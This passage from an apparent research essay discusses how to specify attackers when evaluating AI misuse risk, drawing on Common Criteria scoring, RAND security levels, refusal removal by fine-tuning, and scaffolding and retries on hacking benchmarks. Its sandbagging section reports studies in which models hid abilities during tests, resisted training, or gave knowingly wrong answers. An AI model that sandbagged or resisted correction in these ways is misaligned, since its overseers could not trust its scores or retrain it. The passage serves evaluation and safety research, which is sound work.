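The testers can reasonably be counted as experts, since Schell had written his doctoral thesis on Multics. This adds 3 points, which leaves the whole exercise in the Moderate band but moves the easiest break-in from Basic to Enhanced-Basic. Multics would then pass the two lowest levels of assessment instead of failing all five. That change is uncertain because 86 hours is only an upper limit on the time the easiest break-in took. If it took two weeks or less, it would score no more than 9 even with expert testers, which is still Basic.

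The pair do not qualify as "multiple experts", because the manual reserves that grade for attacks that need expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography, and these break-ins did not. Counting the pair that way would take the whole exercise to 20 points and into the High band.

The claim that the break-ins worked only because the team was special can therefore be measured. For expertise, it is worth 3 points, which would make Multics look somewhat stronger but would not make it secure against a capable agent. Under the pass rule, the lowest-scoring break-in matters most, so 8 is a fairer summary than 15.

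### What a rating can and cannot do

The points are conventions, and Common Criteria warns that they are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for other technologies. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, evaluators of smart cards use different tables and values. The scale has no points for motivation and accounts for detection only through the window of opportunity, so staying hidden, which was central to the Multics ground rule, affects the score very little.

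The rating is useful because it shows where two evaluators disagree. If one counts Schell as an expert and the other does not, both can see that this accounts for a 3-point difference in their ratings. A ground rule about "a real agent" contains nothing comparably specific for them to debate.

A specification also determines how thoroughly evaluators must search and when they can stop. At the two lowest levels, they need to know the flaws described in public bulletins and security mailing lists. From the third level, they must also search conference papers and university theses, and at the top two they must follow a planned method. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test for weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit. This limits the cost of an evaluation, but the certificate then gives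 little information about resistance to attackers above the chosen level.

### Specifications for attacks that involve AI

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report, applies the same approach to AI security. It considers how well a laboratory must protect its weights, and against whom. It defines five levels of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind an attempted theft.

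| Level | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institution on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
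| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Multics team would be near level 2, with several weeks of one person's work and computer time worth roughly $12,000 today. The foreign agent it stood in for would be at level 4 or 5.

RAND's levels describe an attacker who is trying to steal a model. Capability evaluations mostly concern an attacker who already has some access to a model and wants to use it against someone else. The levels still help specify the attacker's people, time and money, but they leave out how the attacker reaches the model and what the model adds to the attacker's abilities.

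Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* divides a cyberattack into stages, from gathering information about the target to acting inside its network, and examines how much AI could lower the attacker's costs at each stage. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 real instances of people using AI in cyberattacks, identified seven typical attack patterns, and looked for the stages that currently hinder attackers. They then built 50 test challenges covering different stages.

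How much a model helps an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 50 days: 2 to study the target, 3 to write a convincing email, 40 to find and exploit a flaw, and 5 to move through the network. A model that halves the time for the first two stages saves 2.5 days, which leaves the attack's time score on the Common Criteria scale at 7. A model that halves the third stage saves 20 days, which brings the total down to 30 and the score down to 4. Impressive results on a test of email writing could therefore be almost useless for estimating the change in risk.

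The time and resources an attack requires also depend on who is attacking. An expert might need 40 days to find the flaw, while a novice might never find it, so the same model could save the expert some time and give the novice a new ability. The DeepMind framework therefore works best alongside an attacker specification. Common Criteria anticipates part of this problem, noting that attackers usually need expertise to use powerful equipment, but may not if other people build and freely distribute tools that take little skill to use. A capable AI model can be such a tool.

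### The dimensions of an AI misuser

The five Common Criteria factors need some rearranging to describe a person who misuses AI. Time and equipment become tools and budget, and expertise becomes skill. Knowledge of the target and the window of opportunity both concern the target and its defenders. Access to the model needs a separate category because the model is a piece of the attacker's equipment that the developer may control and be able to withdraw. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests assuming that the attacker knows how the developer's safeguards work, even if the attacker cannot switch them off.

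The table gives plausible starting points for three attackers. An actual specification would replace them with exact versions, budgets and time periods. It would also need to cover mixed cases, such as a novice with a large budget or a criminal group that has recruited a scientist.

| Dimension | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | An ordinary account with safeguards on, or an open-weight model used as downloaded | Many accounts, hosted fine-tuning, and open-weight models retrained to stop refusing | All of these, models of its own, and possibly stolen weights |
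| Tools and budget | Ready-made scaffolds, up to about $1,000, days or weeks | Custom scaffolds and existing attack infrastructure, up to about $1 million, months | Purpose-built tools and large computing facilities, $10 million or much more, years |
| Skill | Little training in the subject, and limited ability to spot the model's mistakes | Experienced hackers, but usually few scientists | Specialists in many fields, some with knowledge that is not public |
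| Target and defenders | Whatever is poorly protected, with little ability to avoid detection | Organisations that can pay, with freedom to move on when defenders respond | Particular, well-defended targets, often with a need to stay hidden for months |

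## Access to the model: removing refusals and fine-tuning

A novice with an ordinary account and a state with stolen weights could get very different help from the same model. The state can train away the model's refusals and then fine-tune it to do the harmful task better. Evaluators who do neither may be testing a weaker tool than the state would have.

### What a refusal hides

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on these questions, but the model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy outscored the experts.

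The zero was due to the model's safeguards, not a lack of knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by researchers at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and with them removed. Measuring this gap requires testing a helpful-only version of the model as well as the released one.

Refusals affect some tests far more than others, and a helpful-only version of the model matters most when a test closely resembles the harm itself. In most of OpenAI's biology tests, harmless questions stood in for dangerous ones, and the model rarely refused to answer. It never refused a hacking task. OpenAI's closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so OpenAI didn't use a helpful-only version of o3 for that comparison.

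Safeguards outside the model can distort a score in a less obvious way. When its filters flag a request, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can hand it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this happened to independent testers partway through science tasks. The switch was recorded in a separate log, not in the response, so anyone who overlooked the log would have measured a mixture of two models. The testers had to report results both with and without the affected tasks.

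A version with fewer safeguards can still refuse harmful requests, unlike a helpful-only version. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to a few trusted partners, lacks Fable 5's blocks on biology and cybersecurity. But its successor, Mythos 5.1, still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic needed a separate helpful-only version for its influence-campaign test.

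### Who can get a model that does not refuse

Anyone can get an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests, and most people would not have to train it themselves. According to CFG, a European think tank, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. A realistic novice may therefore start with one of these models, so testing only the official download would understate the capabilities available to that novice.

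An attacker who uses an open-weight model gives up some capability, but less than they would have at the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also get the equivalent of a helpful-only model, if they had the skill to train it and the hardware to run it. A user of a hosted model gets this only when the safeguards fail. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most such a user could achieve. That is a sensible upper limit for one model used alone, though most users would fall well short of it.

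### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after release, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the model. It judged the danger against the "High" threshold in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect data on the harmful subject and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. On RAND's scale, that budget falls between those of a crime syndicate and a leading state institution on a routine operation.

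The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, while the model's general science scores stayed about the same. They then trained one copy in biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They did not train the model to improve AI systems, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought it was far from the threshold for that risk.

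The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines results from the study with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the experts' 20% |
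| Laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points lower | No human score |
| Five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No human score, but OpenAI expected a professional to solve all five |

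The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and o3 also comes first on that test in the model card, which reports results for the final release version. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Fine-tuning helped a good deal in biology, partly by removing refusals and partly by improving the model's answers. It made almost no difference in hacking, where the model had no refusals to remove and mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts,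 but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and OpenAI released it. The company also argued that the release would add little to the risk, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this argument is weak on its own. Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last, while these small increases added up to a dangerous level.

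OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This made the comparison cautious in one respect, because it probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by contrast.

OpenAI was stronger than the specified attacker in some ways and possibly weaker in others. Few outsiders have training software as good, but the researchers had fairly little training data, used simple scaffolds and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. METR (2025) reviewed the method and notes that better-resourced actors were outside its scope. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could get for free. The failure to reach High is good evidence about what a criminal group with a few million dollars could do, but much weaker evidence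 about what a state could do.

METR had also asked for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

### Combining a safeguarded model with an open one

An attacker can use one model to train another, but OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 treated the two models as alternatives. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers could make the open model more dangerous.

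They collected answers to harmless chemistry questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reason to refuse them. They used these answers to fine-tune open models that already lacked refusals, and then tested the models on eight tasks about making or processing chemical weapons. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

share recovered = (fine-tuned open model − original open model) ÷ (Claude without safeguards − original open model)

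Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and the smallest model tested recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on an open model's own answers, helped little or made the results worse, so the improvement came from Claude.

The safeguards still had some effect: in a direct comparison, harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap and harmless ones 33.7%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. But the strength of the source model mattered more. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus brought the same Llama model 71.1% of the way to the older Claude's level. Another developer's release of a better model had therefore made Llama more dangerous in an attacker's hands, even though Llama's weights had not changed.

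These percentages use Claude, not a competent chemist, as the top of the scale. On harmless chemistry tasks for which journals had published expert procedures, those procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8. Recovering 38.8% of the gap between Llama and Claude would raise Llama's score only to about 1.5. The scores also came from another language model, which detected just 50.9% of planted mistakes, although its judgments matched those of human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared. Nobody tried to make anything from the instructions, and in chemistry one wrong temperature or solvent can ruin the product. The effect also shrank quickly with distance from chemistry, and answers about biology recovered only 16.9% of the gap.

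Nevertheless, the study identifies a gap in evaluations that test models separately. Llama alone lacked the knowledge and Claude would have refused the request, so such tests could have cleared both. OpenAI's gpt-oss study partly tested this combination. OpenAI used o3 to create some of the biology training data. It also trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by an unreleased predecessor of o3, but that training did not help. Answers from a stronger model may therefore be more useful for written chemistry than for long hacking tasks. However, OpenAI could only use the models of 2025, and an attacker today can train on the outputs of much better ones.

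Developers have begun to watch for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 flag requests related to it. Distillation is harder to recognise when every question is one an honest chemistry student might ask. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a Claude system behind strict filters, which refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions. The harmless answers they could still get from it closed 49.0% of the gap, slightly more than answers from an unguarded model did.

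### When the model itself holds back

Besides refusing openly or doing its best, a model might do badly on purpose without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did this only during tests, every attacker, even one who used a hosted model and could not fine-tune it, would have a more capable tool than the evaluators had measured.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created an artificial version of the problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Since the password restored full performance, the researchers knew how much ability the training had hidden and could check how much of it they recovered without the password.

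Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked very well at recovering hidden abilities. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden ability on other kinds. When the researchers had no good answers for the model to copy and could only grade its attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. These results were encouraging for the use of fine-tuning as a check. The main worry was future models that hide abilities beyond any human's, because nobody could write the examples needed to train them.

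*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 hours of prompting the models and probing their internal activity, the second team classified only one correctly. It got two right once it could also train the models. But training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Some honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

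In that experiment, training the model on examples from tasks it was performing normally did not stop it from holding back on others, in contrast to the 2024 result. Training it not to refuse also failed. A helpful-only version can therefore still hide what it can do, and laboratories that only remove refusals have not fully elicited the model's capabilities.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied whether a model could resist reinforcement learning. This training can only strengthen good answers that the model sometimes produces, so a model could resist it by never trying them. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code whenever its input contained signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the test cases normally and about 20% when the signs were present. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap in the most thoroughly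 trained version. In a similar experiment with biology questions, the model's accuracy in the apparent evaluations fell during training, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance within about ten training steps in biology and a hundred in coding. A separate model monitoring the output could also distinguish the resisting model from a weak one. But Jang and colleagues had deliberately built in the resistance, using one family of models and one training algorithm. Taylor and colleagues warn that deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to.

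Jang and colleagues also looked for such behaviour in leading commercial models. When a prompt told the models only that they were in training, they rarely tried to protect themselves from it. Some knowingly gave wrong answers to biology questions because they judged the information dangerous, a form of refusal that looks like ignorance to an evaluator. With much fuller hints, including a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points. In another version, the models learned about their training from files they came across. Even with the fewest hints, a separate model judged that they had tried to avoid being changed in 17.9% of runs. These situations were contrived, but the results make it hard to assume that a low score always reflects what the model can do.

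This matters for the gpt-oss study, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning and which Jang and colleagues used as the template for their biology experiment. A model resisting training could in principle have produced the flat hacking scores OpenAI saw. There's no sign that gpt-oss resisted. It improved in biology under the same kind of training, and its hacking scores still did not rise when OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning on hacking.

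The best current evidence favours combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Emil Ryd and colleagues tried to recover a model's hidden abilities when only weaker models could supervise it. The Decoder reports that they had first trained the model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the weaker models' answers stopped this behaviour, and reinforcement learning then restored the full ability, but neither worked reliably alone. This partly solves the problem of missing examples, since the examples need not be as good as the model. But the method failed if the model could tell training from real use, because it could then perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Other researchers are looking for signs of suppression inside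 the model, as in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). This approach would depend less on how the model chooses to behave.

### What a test without fine-tuning misses

If an attacker has only an ordinary account on a hosted service, evaluators lose little by skipping fine-tuning, as long as they test a helpful-only version of the model. The attacker cannot retrain the model and will usually get less from it than the evaluators did. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers is still worthwhile as a check for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms in tests might perform better for this attacker.

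A test without fine-tuning may understate what a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can do, but none of these experiments measured by how much. Evaluators could find out by buying the same service and training the model through it, subject to the same checks on their data. This would closely resemble the Air Force team's purchase of computer time at MIT.

Testing an open-weight model without fine-tuning understates the risk wherever the model refuses. On the questions about biological threats, evaluators would have reported a score of zero for a model that could outscore experts. Training the model in the harmful subject can add further capability, but the gain varies from substantial in biology to almost nothing in hacking, so evaluators have to measure it for each model and subject. Any safety margin also has to allow for attackers who keep training the same weights on answers from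 newer models.

A test without fine-tuning also understates the risk from stolen closed weights. The developer can correct this, but outside evaluators usually cannot because they do not have the weights. Whether fine-tuning is worth the work depends on how likely a theft is. A laboratory that could keep out a crime syndicate but not a state should assume a state's resources when it fine-tunes.

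## Tools, scaffolding and computing budget

An attacker who cannot retrain a model can still choose the software that runs it, how long it works on a problem and how often it tries again. These choices require no access to the weights, so an ordinary customer can make many of them. In one experiment, the same model solved 26 of 85 hacking puzzles with a basic setup and 79 with a better setup and more attempts.

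### How a scaffold works

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold turns some of that text into actions and shows the model the results. Most scaffolds run a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record.
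4. The model reads the updated record and proposes its next action, changing its approach if the last one failed.

The loop stops when the model succeeds or gives up, or when it reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a widely used hacking test with 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. In each puzzle the model must find a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it has broken in. The model can run commands in an isolated container and can keep working after submitting a wrong flag. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still uses these puzzles to test small models that run on a local computer.

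Suppose the flag is in an encrypted file. A model without tools has to work through the arithmetic in its answer, and one wrong digit ruins the result. Inside a scaffold, the same model, with no added information about encryption, can write a short program to do the arithmetic exactly, run it, and use any error messages to correct it.

### Project Naptime

The jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite came from adding such a loop. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought Meta's CyberSecEval 2 made its tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would exploit a flaw in it, and nothing else. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program.

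Project Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to submit answers for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt to get a fair baseline. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, where 1.00 means the model fully solved every task.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Naptime, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 20 tries |
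|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Extra tries with the original prompt, which gave the model no tools, helped much less than the scaffold did. Every success with that prompt was a partial solution worth half a point, so Glazunov and Brand expected the scores to level off around 0.50 however many tries the model had.

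The two weaker models gained much less from the tools, partly because the prompt did not include the fact that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov and Brand report their budget in steps and tries rather than dollars.

### Palisade's plain agent

Later in 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research got a similar improvement on InterCode using well-known techniques (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). They dropped 15 puzzles that were broken or needed images or missing web pages, and ran GPT-4o on the other 85. In the baseline, the model could take ten actions and saw only its last five actions and their outputs, with each output cut to 500 characters. It solved 26 puzzles.

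The researchers then showed the model its full history, installed more hacking tools, and gave it 30 turns and five attempts per puzzle. They also had it write out its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. With these changes GPT-4o solved 79 puzzles, or 81 (95%) when OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plan. The extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since ten attempts with the baseline scaffold raised the total to only 43. The study doesn't report a cost in dollars, but the improvements took the team weeks.

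Turtayev and colleagues also removed features from the best version one at a time. Without planning it solved 78 puzzles, and with 10 turns instead of 30 it solved 77. The scaffold change that reduced the total most, to 73, was switching off an OpenAI feature that made the model write its commands in a valid format. An evaluator could easily overlook this setting and blame the model for the failures.

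The model sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other puzzles, so its training data may have included some of the answers. Memorised answers would also have raised the baseline score, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gain, although more attempts give a model more chances to recall one.

### What $36 buys

Palisade's result depended on people who knew how to improve a scaffold. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led team (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) asked what an attacker could gain by spending a little money on computing and letting the model improve itself. They assumed that the attacker had an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and an existing scaffold, but no help from experts or stronger models. The computing budget was eight hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, at a total cost of less than $36.

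In the baseline, the model had one attempt of up to 20 rounds at each of 36 InterCode puzzles and solved 58% on average. The best use of the computing budget raised this score by more than 40%, to above 81%.

The budget covered 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, or five attempts of 50 rounds. The attacker could instead have the model read the record of each failed attempt and write a note on what to stop doing and what to try next. This worked best, though it took more computing, which limited the attacker to 15 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs, or having it redesign the scaffold, used up most of the budget before the attack began.

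The weakest attacker on RAND's scale can spend $1,000, nearly thirty times the $36 budget. That budget excludes the labour of writing the software, but Wei and colleagues published their code, so a later attacker could skip much of that work.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

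P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). In the Princeton study, one run through the 36 puzzles took 1.12 GPU-hours, which works out to about 14 cents per attempt at a puzzle. Fifty attempts would therefore cost about $7.

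Evaluators who make only a few attempts can easily miss an attack that has a 5% chance of succeeding each time. Ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. An evaluator would need to see 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. It therefore applies to one task at a time, and using the average score for a whole test gives badly wrong answers. In Palisade's baseline, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in one attempt, or about 31%. With that figure as p, the formula predicts a score of 97% after ten attempts, but the actual score was 51%. The model could solve some puzzles fairly reliably but had almost no chance on others, so retrying those rarely helped.

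Researchers avoid this error by running the model several times on each task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, they estimate its chance of at least one success in k attempts as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, if a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The researchers then average the results across tasks.

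An attacker also has to recognise success. In hacking this is usually easy, because the program crashes or the secret file opens. It is much harder in biology, where someone who asks for a procedure fifty times gets fifty procedures and may have to test each one in a lab.

Finally, the attacker must be able to start again after a failure. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program or guessing passwords from a stolen file can do this. It is much harder on a live system that locks an account after several wrong passwords or blocks the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues treat such a target as allowing one attempt. A test that resets a simulated network and lets the model try thirty times may therefore give the tester an advantage that a real intruder would not have.

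An attacker can sometimes practise on a copy of the target, as the Multics team did at Rome. Someone who can install the target's software on their own machine can make hundreds of attempts and use only the successful one on the real system. Evaluators should therefore allow many attempts for the parts of an attack that someone could rehearse, and few for the rest.

### Longer attempts

An attacker can also use the computing budget for fewer, longer attempts. In one of Naptime's tests, the model had to find an input that crashed a program by corrupting its memory. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 tries of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of tries raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the step limit raised it to 0.76.

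The Princeton team's model did no better when a single attempt ran past 40 rounds. It often repeated the same command without making progress, and long records could fill its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. More tokens therefore help only if the model can use them, and the best balance between longer attempts and more attempts varies.

Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. Of the seven earlier studies and safety reports they compared, only the British and American AI safety institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 repeated attempts and varied their length. It allowed up to ten attempts and up to 100 rounds.

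### The same model at 70% and 100%

The clearest recent comparisons come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The games require a model to explore, remember what it finds and plan, as a long attack would, though they involve no hacking or biology. The score also depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the official scaffold handled memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised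 old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, gives results for a newer model in both kinds of scaffold, with the cost of each run. ARC Prize tested the model on games it keeps private.

| Reasoning effort | Score in standard scaffold | Score in scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models | Cost in standard scaffold | Cost in adapted scaffold |
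|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapted scaffold scored higher and cost less. It also made a larger reasoning budget seem less useful. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point in the adapted one, where the model was already close to a perfect score at low effort. An evaluator using only the standard scaffold might have concluded that an attacker needs maximum reasoning effort to do well.

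The pattern continued with the next release. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in the adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. The choice of scaffold may have changed which model came first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard scaffold with 81.2%, but on ARC Prize's leaderboard of best results it has 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

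The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a fair way to compare models from different companies. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but an attacker will use whatever works best. OpenAI already used its two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so ordinary customers had a better setup than the official testers. The realism guideline rules out this kind of handicap.

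Attackers can also download other people's scaffolds. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents produced the higher score itself, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

Readers often cannot tell what tools and settings a study used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. When a paper doesn't say, a low score could be due to the model or to a setting that any user could have changed.

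### Scaffolds that add nothing or do harm

More elaborate scaffolds don't always perform better. METR's simplest design beat two public ones. Palisade tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposed five actions at each step and the scaffold pursued the two most promising. It did no better than a simpler design, which often solved a puzzle in one or two turns.

Naptime also produced some poor results. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution from the memory corruption tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 on one try without the scaffold and 0.22 with it. With 20 tries, the scaffold raised the score from 0.32 to 0.58, so a tester who allowed only one try would have wrongly concluded that the scaffold did not help. To succeed inside Naptime, a model had to request code, write a valid program, run the target and report the result, and a mistake at any stage could spoil the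 attempt.

The strongest evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from a different kind of test, one that measures bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and flattery. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored more than 60,000 answers from six models on these traits. Two of the three scaffolds changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. The third lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, largely because it split up multiple-choice questions and dropped the answer options from most of the pieces. The effect also varied between models. On the flattery questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

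These results are compatible with the large gains in hacking. A model answering a question about bias has no program to run and no error message to learn from, so the loop helps it little. Scaffolds should matter most in tasks with many steps and clear feedback, which are more typical of hacking than of writing a persuasive message. Because a scaffold's effect also differs between models, evaluators cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to every later model.

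### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

The evidence so far is mixed on whether better models will need less help, which would make the choice of scaffold less important over time. In Naptime's buffer overflow tests, the stronger models gained far more from the scaffold than the weaker ones because they could use the tools properly.

On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted scaffold added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted score was 2.9 times the standard score for Sol, but only 1.6 and 1.4 times for the two newer models. However, scores cannot exceed 100%, and the adapted scaffold closed nearly all of the remaining gap for the newer models, compared with less than a third for Sol. The figures also mix public and private games. Nothing in them suggests that the scaffold has stopped mattering, although improvements in the model have sometimes mattered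 more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, far above the 7.8% that Sol scored about two months earlier. In METR's GPT-4 study, too, OpenAI's further training raised the score much more than METR's best scaffold did.

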